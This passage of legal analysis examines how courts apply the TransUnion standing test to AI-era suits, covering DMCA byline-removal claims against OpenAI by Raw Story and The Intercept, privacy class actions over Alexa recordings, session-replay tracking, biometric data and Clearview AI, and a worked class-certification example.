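Dinerstein's last theory was that a broken promise is itself an injury. He had a very close historical analog, because common-law courts awarded a token sum, called nominal damages, for breaches of contract that caused the plaintiff no loss. Sykes assumed that he was right about the history but still rejected the argument, writing that a historical record is "necessary, but not sufficient". In her view, old courts treated a bare breach as a legal injury, and *TransUnion* requires a factual one. She acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit had held the opposite in *Denning v. Bond Pharmacy* (2022), but said that it had not engaged with the logic of *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*.

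This is the most doubtful part of the decision. Under *TransUnion*, judges are supposed to use history to decide which harms are real, but on Sykes's approach even a plaintiff with a perfect historical analog may lose. Her opinion twice quotes Chief Justice Roberts's lone dissent in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021). The other eight justices held that nominal damages can redress a completed violation of a legal right, although they were deciding whether a court could provide a remedy, not whether an injury existed. Sykes also cites the law professor William Baude, who found it hard to see how nominal damages fit with *Spokeo*. Courts have awarded such damages for centuries, so his observation can equally be read as a criticism of *Spokeo*.

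### Two judges on missing bylines

News publishers have an advantage over Dinerstein because they own what went into the training set. In February 2024, Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in the federal trial court in Manhattan, and The Intercept filed a separate suit there. Both suits rely on section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 rather than on privacy claims. That section prohibits intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the title or the copyright notice, from a work if the person removing it has reason to know that this will help or hide an infringement.

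A publisher must register its articles with the Copyright Office before suing for ordinary infringement, and many online outlets do not. Courts have generally not required registration for a section 1202 claim, and the statute provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of loss. The Intercept's complaint included a tally of 5,026 distinct web addresses, according to Rakoff (2025), the opinion in its case. If each address were a separate violation, damages would range from about $12.6 million to about $126 million.

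Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the first suit, *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2024). The publishers alleged that OpenAI had put thousands of their articles into three training sets without author, title or copyright information. They compared this to copyright infringement and, more generally, to interference with property. McMahon wrote that section 1202 does not protect that kind of property right. A company could copy a whole article without violating the section, as long as it kept the byline and copyright notice attached. She wrote that Congress's purpose was to prevent fraud and misinformation in the electronic marketplace.

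McMahon also found no historical analog for removing an author's name from a text that nobody else then sees. The publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy of an article without the author's name in response to a specific question. Without that allegation, she thought, they were making the *TransUnion* dissent's argument that breach of a duty owed to a particular person is enough of an injury. *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2024) describes the decision as the first to dismiss such a claim for lack of standing.

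The publishers also wanted an injunction making OpenAI remove the stripped articles from its training sets. OpenAI conceded that this claim had historical analogs, because courts have long heard suits over words published under the wrong name or without credit. The dispute was over how likely ChatGPT was to reproduce one of these publishers' articles. McMahon considered this a remote possibility, given how much other text ChatGPT had learned from. The complaint cited figures on plagiarism by an earlier version, but she found they did not show a substantial risk from the current one. She decided this from the complaint alone, although how often a language model repeats its training text is a question for evidence.

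In The Intercept's case, Judge Jed Rakoff let nearly the same claim go ahead, also in November 2024, and explained why in an opinion the following February. He acknowledged that the right in section 1202 was fairly new but found that violating it caused "the same kind of harm long recognized in copyright suits", as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The violation harmed property and weakened the incentive to create, which copyright exists to protect. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows AI copyright suits, noted with surprise that Rakoff never mentioned McMahon's ruling.

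The complaints differed. The Intercept alleged that some of ChatGPT's output had mimicked its articles (Levi and Broitman, 2024, *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases*). It also explained that the bylines disappeared when OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract text from web pages. Dragnet copies only the main article, without the copyright notice. Newspaper can capture the author and title, but The Intercept alleged that OpenAI chose not to use that function. These details made it more plausible that OpenAI had removed the information deliberately, but they do not explain the disagreement about harm. Rakoff allowed only the claim that OpenAI had removed the information, and he dismissed the other DMCA claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Mealey's, 2025).

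The judges differed mainly in how broadly they described the harm. McMahon asked whether courts had ever treated the removal of identifying information, without dissemination, as an injury. Almost any right that Congress created recently will fail a test that narrow, because Congress created it to cover something the old law did not. Rakoff asked whether the harm belonged to the family of harms that copyright law deals with. Nearly every right in the copyright statute will pass that test, whatever it protects. The choice of analog also decided how much dissemination mattered, because defamation requires an audience, while a person can infringe a copyright by making a copy that no one else reads.

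### The Second Circuit revives Raw Story

McMahon had allowed the publishers to propose a new complaint. They added details about how OpenAI had put their articles into its training sets, but she refused the amendment in April 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. By then the copyright suits against OpenAI were being combined before Sidney Stein, another judge in the same court. Raw Story Media asked him to reconsider, pointing out that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined litigation had survived a challenge to standing on this claim. Stein declined in June 2025, and the publishers appealed. As a fallback, they asked for access to OpenAI's records on whether it had disseminated their articles.

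*2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that at the argument on 18 March 2026, one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether the company's system duplicated articles while removing the information. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit vacated the dismissal by two votes to one. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, found that the publishers had standing because they had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorized copies of their articles while removing the information. Unauthorized copying is one of the oldest harms in copyright law. The court ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Raw Story (2026), the lead plaintiff's own news site.

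The majority left "for another day" whether removing copyright information is an injury even without copying, and so did not choose between McMahon and Rakoff on that question. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in dissent that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had copied their articles with the bylines intact. McMahon had made a similar point at the end of her order, writing that the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their work without paying.

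Jacobs's objection is strong. Section 1202 does not prohibit copying, and *TransUnion* requires standing for each claim separately, so it is odd for a harm that belongs to one claim to support another. The majority's best answer is that, on the facts alleged, copying the article and removing the byline were a single act, because OpenAI removed the bylines by making a copy that left them out. That answer is enough if standing requires only that the challenged conduct injured the plaintiff, but not if the injury must come from the feature that made the conduct illegal.

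The ruling binds the court hearing the combined suits against OpenAI, so other publishers there can use the same theory. The theory may help less against a developer that copied articles under a license and then removed the bylines. The ruling could also bring fair use, the defense that some unlicensed copying is lawful, into a claim about bylines, because OpenAI may argue that lawful copying harmed nobody. Courts normally assume at this stage that the plaintiff's legal theory is correct, which is a reason to doubt that this argument would defeat standing. The publishers still have to prove that OpenAI extracted their articles in the way they describe, and that it had reason to know that the missing information would help or hide infringement. No court has ruled on either point in their case.

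### Does the test disfavor new harms?

Lawyers at Sterne Kessler wrote in *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) that courts must find a traditional harm in a field where little is traditional. In *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argued that the Supreme Court understands privacy harms too narrowly, and that judges who block a statutory right to sue upset a compromise Congress reached when it wrote the law.

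AI training fits the older privacy and reputation torts badly because many of them depend on what other people learn or think, and a training set may have no human reader. If a company trains a model on someone's medical history, the person may reasonably feel wronged even if no employee ever opens the file, but defamation and public disclosure don't cover that grievance. Copyright claims fit better because copyright law has always covered copying itself. The historical-analog test is therefore harder for patients to meet than for publishers, and the difference comes more from which interests the old law protected as property than from how new the technology is.

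The privacy torts are also newer than the word "traditional" suggests. American courts began to recognize them only after Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in 1890, partly in response to portable cameras and the popular press. Judges of that period could treat a harm from new technology as a ground for suit, and under *TransUnion* the torts they recognized now count as traditional. Congress should arguably have at least as much freedom today to let people sue over harms from new technology.

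The *TransUnion* majority defended the test by arguing that courts need some limit that Congress cannot remove. History at least gives judges something to consult besides their own views, and the majority warned them against relying on "contemporary, evolving beliefs" about which suits belong in federal court.

That argument justifies having a limit, but it does not show that history provides a clear one. McMahon and Rakoff worked in the same courthouse and applied the same sentence of *TransUnion* to the same statute, but they reached opposite results because the test does not specify how broadly to describe the harm. Still, the AI cases do not support the claim that the test excludes all new harms. Publishers have mostly won on standing, and Dinerstein's facts were weak under almost any approach.

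Defenders also point out that people without federal standing can often sue in state court, and Sykes wrote that novel state-law claims like Dinerstein's belong there. But a publisher that lacks standing to sue under section 1202 cannot take that claim to state court, because federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over copyright claims.

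## Privacy class actions over AI products: recordings, leaked data and faces

A publisher that sues over training data can point to the article OpenAI copied. Someone who sues because a product recorded them may have to show what the recording contained, since a court may find that only some recordings invade privacy. If the recordings differ from person to person, standing can differ too, and a judge may find that the class fails the predominance requirement even though the named plaintiff has a good claim.

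### Popa v. Microsoft

Ashley Popa visited the website of a pet-supply chain that used Clarity, a Microsoft program that records clicks, mouse movements and typed text so that the site's owner can replay the visit. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law for herself and other visitors. Rakoff (2025), in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, held for the Ninth Circuit that she had suffered no concrete harm. At most, Clarity had collected her pet-store preferences and the name of her street. He compared Clarity's monitoring to a store clerk watching shoppers to see which aisles are popular. The common law addressed much more serious intrusions, such as a neighbor spending two weeks photographing someone's bedroom through a telescope.

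Popa argued that breaking a privacy statute is always a concrete harm, and the Ninth Circuit had come close to holding this in some earlier opinions. Rakoff answered that the common law had "no free-roaming privacy right", only four separate torts, and that a plaintiff must compare her own experience with one of them. He left open whether the same software could harm someone if it captured sensitive medical or financial information. The Ninth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, with no judge voting for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*.

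Rakoff, a New York trial judge sitting temporarily on the Ninth Circuit, also let The Intercept sue OpenAI because its alleged injury broadly resembled copyright harms. His two rulings are consistent if copyright protects a single interest and privacy law protects several.

### From one plaintiff to a class

In June 2026 Judge Trina Thompson, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to certify classes in *Ingraham v. Capital One*. The plaintiffs, who had applied for credit cards on the bank's website, said its tracking tools passed details such as their employment and citizenship status to Meta, Google and others. Those details are closer to the sensitive information that *Popa* left open. Thompson found too many individual questions about what the tools had shared and who had consented. *Three Keys to Defeating Class Certification in Pixel Cases*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons,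 explains that standing was an additional ground. Not every application led to a transmission, and browser settings affected what the tools sent. The two sides disagreed about what the tools had sent about the one remaining named plaintiff.

A month earlier Thompson had dismissed another named plaintiff, Ingraham, for lack of standing. After suing, Ingraham had applied for two more Capital One cards on the same website, so Thompson found that he had not shown an actual expectation of privacy. She wrote that she would have to make the same inquiry for every class member. Her reasoning is questionable because Ingraham's later applications are weak evidence of whether the earlier disclosures harmed him. They suggest that he tolerated the tracking once he knew about it, which is relevant to consent.

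*Lewis v. Magnite*, decided in Los Angeles on 20 July 2026, relied on *Popa* more directly. Magnite, an advertising company, uses a cookie that collects search terms, clicks and locations. The court accepted the Ninth Circuit's rule that a class may include more than a few uninjured people, but held that questions about their injuries still "cannot predominate". Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) contrasts this with *Olean*, where experts could argue about the uninjured share using a statistical model that covered the whole class. The firm, which represents defendants, sees the ruling as a model for other companies. But the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that the cookie collected identifying information and no method for measuring harm across the class. Plaintiffs who offer both might do better, and neither ruling binds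 other judges.

### Alexa: mistaken recordings and voiceprints

Amazon's Alexa devices are supposed to record only after someone says a "wake word", but they sometimes start by mistake, for example when a person named Alexa is in the room or someone mentions a Lexus. The plaintiffs in *Garner v. Amazon* had evidence of one to three such "false wakes" per device per month. In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle certified a damages class of people who had registered a device. Amazon objected that it might never have recorded some of them or reviewed their conversations, but Lasnik ruled that "mere speculation" about individual issues does not defeat certification, according to Top Class Actions' *Amazon Alexa class action alleging privacy violations moves forward*.

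Judge Lasnik refused to certify classes of people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered. Whether they had consented or expected privacy near the device depended on what each person knew. The plaintiffs also had no way to count the unauthorized recordings of each person, as MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class that Lasnik did certify, arguing that it included members without standing (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class*, 2025). The plaintiffs replied that Ninth Circuit law already allowed such classes.

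The registrants then lost for a different reason. On 31 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the named plaintiffs' consumer-protection claim at summary judgment in *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). Amazon had disclosed most of what they complained about, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. Judge Lasnik assumed that they could prove an economic injury, the loss of valuable voice data without payment. He rejected Amazon's standing argument in one sentence, saying it "misapprehends the nature of plaintiffs' claims and alleged damages". He named no historical analog, so the ruling is of little use as a precedent on standing. The registrants asked him in April to revive the class claim, and Amazon opposed this in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

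Three people who had not registered a device may still pursue individual wiretapping claims over false wakes. A private conversation at home is much closer to what intrusion upon seclusion protects than a visit to a pet-supply website. But Amazon argued that many of the recordings contain only noise or a few words without context. Lasnik thought this argument had some merit because Washington law protects only a "private conversation". He wrote that the question "requires a recording-by-recording analysis". He was interpreting the wiretapping statute, but a judge who applied *Popa* to a class would probably have to do the same analysis to decide standing.

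A suit over a different Alexa feature, Voice ID, avoids this difficulty. Voice ID learns to recognize a user from a few spoken phrases. The plaintiffs sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. In November 2025, in *Gunderson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois largely granted their request to proceed as a class of people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint. About 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled. At BIPA's minimum of $1,000 for a negligent violation, one payment per user would total about $1.18 billion. The court rejected Michael Gunderson as a class representative because he was already a plaintiff when he enrolled in Voice ID.

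Amazon denies that Voice ID creates voiceprints. Whether it does should have the same answer for everyone, because they all went through the same enrollment process. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit also upheld certification of a BIPA class of people who had used Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool, which scans faces, as Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers* (2025) reports. These classes are more cohesive than one based on false wakes because BIPA prohibits a single act that the company performs in the same way on each customer.

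### Two rulings on exposed data

In *Kisil v. Illuminate Education, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that parents had no standing to sue a school software company over a data breach. Hackers had broken into the company's systems around the end of 2021, affecting more than three million students. Depending on the child, the data could include grades, economic disadvantage or special-education status, but the company told parents that Social Security numbers were not at risk. No identity theft had occurred in more than three years, so under *TransUnion*'s rule on future risk the parents could not claim damages. The risk was also not imminent enough for an injunction. The court refused to count the parents' distress and the cost of monitoring for fraud, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a remote danger.

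A year later the Ninth Circuit let plaintiffs sue over leaked data even though nobody had misused it. An employee of AmeriBen, which administers health plans, had mistakenly emailed plan members a spreadsheet with other people's names, medical providers, dates of service and bills. The suit concerned more than 74,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *IEC Group Defeats Consumer Class Action Over 2022 Data Breach* (2025). The trial judge dismissed it in August 2025, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Black v. IEC Group*, as *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* (Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer, 2026) recounts. The court compared the disclosure to a breach of confidence and, because AmeriBen had allegedly promised to protect the data, to a breach of contract. It also found support in HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, even though HIPAA does not let individuals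 sue.

The type of data explains only part of the difference. The parents in *Kisil* relied on a general right to privacy and had not properly raised specific torts in the trial court, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether exposing a child's special-education record resembles one of them. The decision is also unpublished and is not binding precedent. In *Black*, a company had sent confidential information to people who should not have had it, and the court did not decide whether a break-in would be enough without evidence that anyone viewed or took the data. Elbert and colleagues note that the *Black* court also acknowledged other circuits' doubts about both analogs. In *Dinerstein*, for instance, the Seventh Circuit denied that a broken promise is in itself a concrete harm.

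*Black* may also help with class certification. If one spreadsheet exposed the same kinds of information about everyone in it, a court can decide once for the whole class whether that was a harm. A breach that exposed one child's grades and another's special-education status raises more individual questions.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copies photographs of people from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a numerical description. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of that person and links to the pages where the pictures appeared. After The New York Times wrote about the company in January 2020, people sued it in several courts.

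The Seventh Circuit ruled on standing in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* in January 2021, five months before *TransUnion*. Melissa Thornley and others had sued in an Illinois state court under the part of BIPA that prohibits companies from profiting from biometric data. They limited their proposed class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation of the statute. Clearview moved the case to federal court and argued that the plaintiffs had standing, while the plaintiffs took the unusual position that they did not. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the plaintiffs and sent the case back to state court, so limiting the class to uninjured people had let them choose their court.

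Other suits stayed in federal court, and judges combined eleven of them in Chicago. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, which was about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. Each class member in Illinois would get ten shares of the settlement, each one in California, New York or Virginia five, and each one elsewhere in the country one.

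*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026) threw out the trial court's approval of this settlement on 13 July 2026. The ruling concerns how class members were represented and does not discuss standing. Illinois members could seek $1,000 to $5,000 per violation under BIPA, whereas people outside the four states had only a weak unjust-enrichment claim. Judge Hamilton thought unequal shares might well be fair, but nobody had negotiated for the people who would get the least. Every named plaintiff who approved the deal belonged to one of the favored state groups. He did not object to the equity stake or to the lack of an injunction.

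The ruling still matters for classes with uninjured members. Hamilton listed earlier cases in which people already harmed and people only at risk of harm had conflicting interests. If a privacy settlement covers both groups, each may need its own representative and lawyer, so a company cannot always avoid the problem of uninjured members by settling.

Standing could still come up when the case returns to the trial court. The nationwide claim rests on what Clearview gained, and the Seventh Circuit has held that a defendant's gain alone is not an injury to the plaintiff. The class could answer that one of the four privacy torts covers appropriating a person's likeness.

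### A worked example

In an invented case, a company sells a voice assistant to 1,000,000 people. The device records 880,000 of them by mistake at least once and never records the other 120,000, or 12%, by mistake. A statute provides $1,000 per person. If all the buyers sue together, the claim is for $1 billion, of which $120 million would go to people the device never recorded by mistake. Assume at first that any mistaken recording is a concrete harm.

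| Rule or stage | Class | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No uninjured members (Second Circuit) | 1,000,000 | Rejected |
| Only a few (First and D.C. Circuits) | 1,000,000 | Probably rejected |
| Many, if the court can remove them later (Ninth Circuit) | 1,000,000 | Certified if company records can identify them |
| Summary judgment in the Ninth Circuit | 1,000,000 at first | Cut to 880,000 if the records are good; uncertain if not |
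| Narrower definition | 880,000, claiming $880 million | Acceptable under all three approaches if any mistaken recording counts as harm |

The 12% share of uninjured members falls between the shares in two classes that appeals courts rejected, roughly 10% in the First Circuit and nearly 13% in the D.C. Circuit. A log of every recording would help the plaintiffs in those courts, because both consider how a judge would remove the uninjured members. But if the log can identify the 120,000 uninjured people, a judge will probably ask why the plaintiffs included them.

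At summary judgment, *Healy* requires evidence from which a jury could infer that unnamed members were harmed. Suppose the company kept no log, and the plaintiffs have only a survey showing that 88% of owners were recorded by mistake. Any one owner is then much more likely than not to have been recorded. But the survey does not identify the 120,000 owners who have no claim, so a court could not tell whom to pay. Gibson Dunn points out that *Healy* did not say what happens if the evidence shows that only some members have standing. Blank Rome's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Class Member Standing in Healy v. Milliman* suggests that a defendant could use such evidence to have the class decertified or the issues narrowed.

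The narrower class could be "everyone whose account log shows a recording that began without the wake word". Membership depends on a log entry rather than on whether the company broke the law, so this is not a fail-safe class. The definition works only if every mistaken recording is a harm.

Suppose a court follows *Popa* and looks at what the device recorded. If it picked up only a television or a slammed door for a quarter of the 880,000, then 220,000 members of the narrower class are uninjured. That is about twice the share that the D.C. Circuit rejected, and the plaintiffs could not identify them from the log. Software could transcribe the recordings and flag those with conversation, but the plaintiffs would have to convince the judge that the software sorted the recordings accurately. They would also have to match each voice to a class member, since the log belongs to an account and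 a household may have several people.

### State courts, injunctions and new statutes

Article III does not apply in state courts, which makes Illinois state court the best place to bring a biometric claim without a concrete harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that a person can sue under BIPA without showing any harm beyond the violation. Google settled a BIPA case in an Illinois state court for $100 million in 2022, and Snap settled one there for $35 million.

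Few people outside Illinois are covered by a comparable statute, and the one-share members of the Clearview class were not. Potential damages under BIPA have also shrunk. Illinois amended the law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person instead of one per scan, and in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the change to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

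State courts also apply the limits of their own statutes. In a student's lawsuit against Illuminate Education over a data breach, the California Supreme Court ruled in May 2026 that a plaintiff suing over a breach of medical records need not prove who viewed them (California Courts Newsroom's *No need to prove health info seen to sue over data breach* (2026)). According to Horvitz & Levy's *Statutory data breach lawsuit fails, but Supreme Court makes it somewhat easier* (2026), the student still lost because neither of the two statutes he relied on made the company liable on the facts he alleged, though he may get a chance to amend his complaint.

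People who face imminent harm can also seek an injunction, and a class that seeks only an injunction does not have to meet the predominance requirement. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union won a permanent injunction against Clearview through a settlement in an Illinois state court. It bars the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. The later class settlement did not extend this restriction.

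Victims get no money from an injunction, however, and the company may be able to end the case by changing its conduct. Holland & Knight (2026), writing about a suit over tracking on a tax-filing website, advises companies to challenge standing for an injunction once they have stopped collecting the data. That makes sense as a rule about future harm, but people who also cannot show a concrete past harm then have no remedy in federal court.

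Legislatures can also write new statutes around harms that courts already recognize. *Black* suggests a statute that could require makers of AI assistants to keep recordings confidential and let people sue when a company discloses one. The New York Senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, and a broader privacy bill is pending in Congress. If a statute allows suits only over "highly offensive" recordings, each plaintiff's harm will closely resemble the old privacy torts, but courts will have to examine the recordings one at a time. Prohibiting all recording without written consent, as BIPA does for biometric data, makes a class easier to certify, but more of its members may lack standing in federal court.
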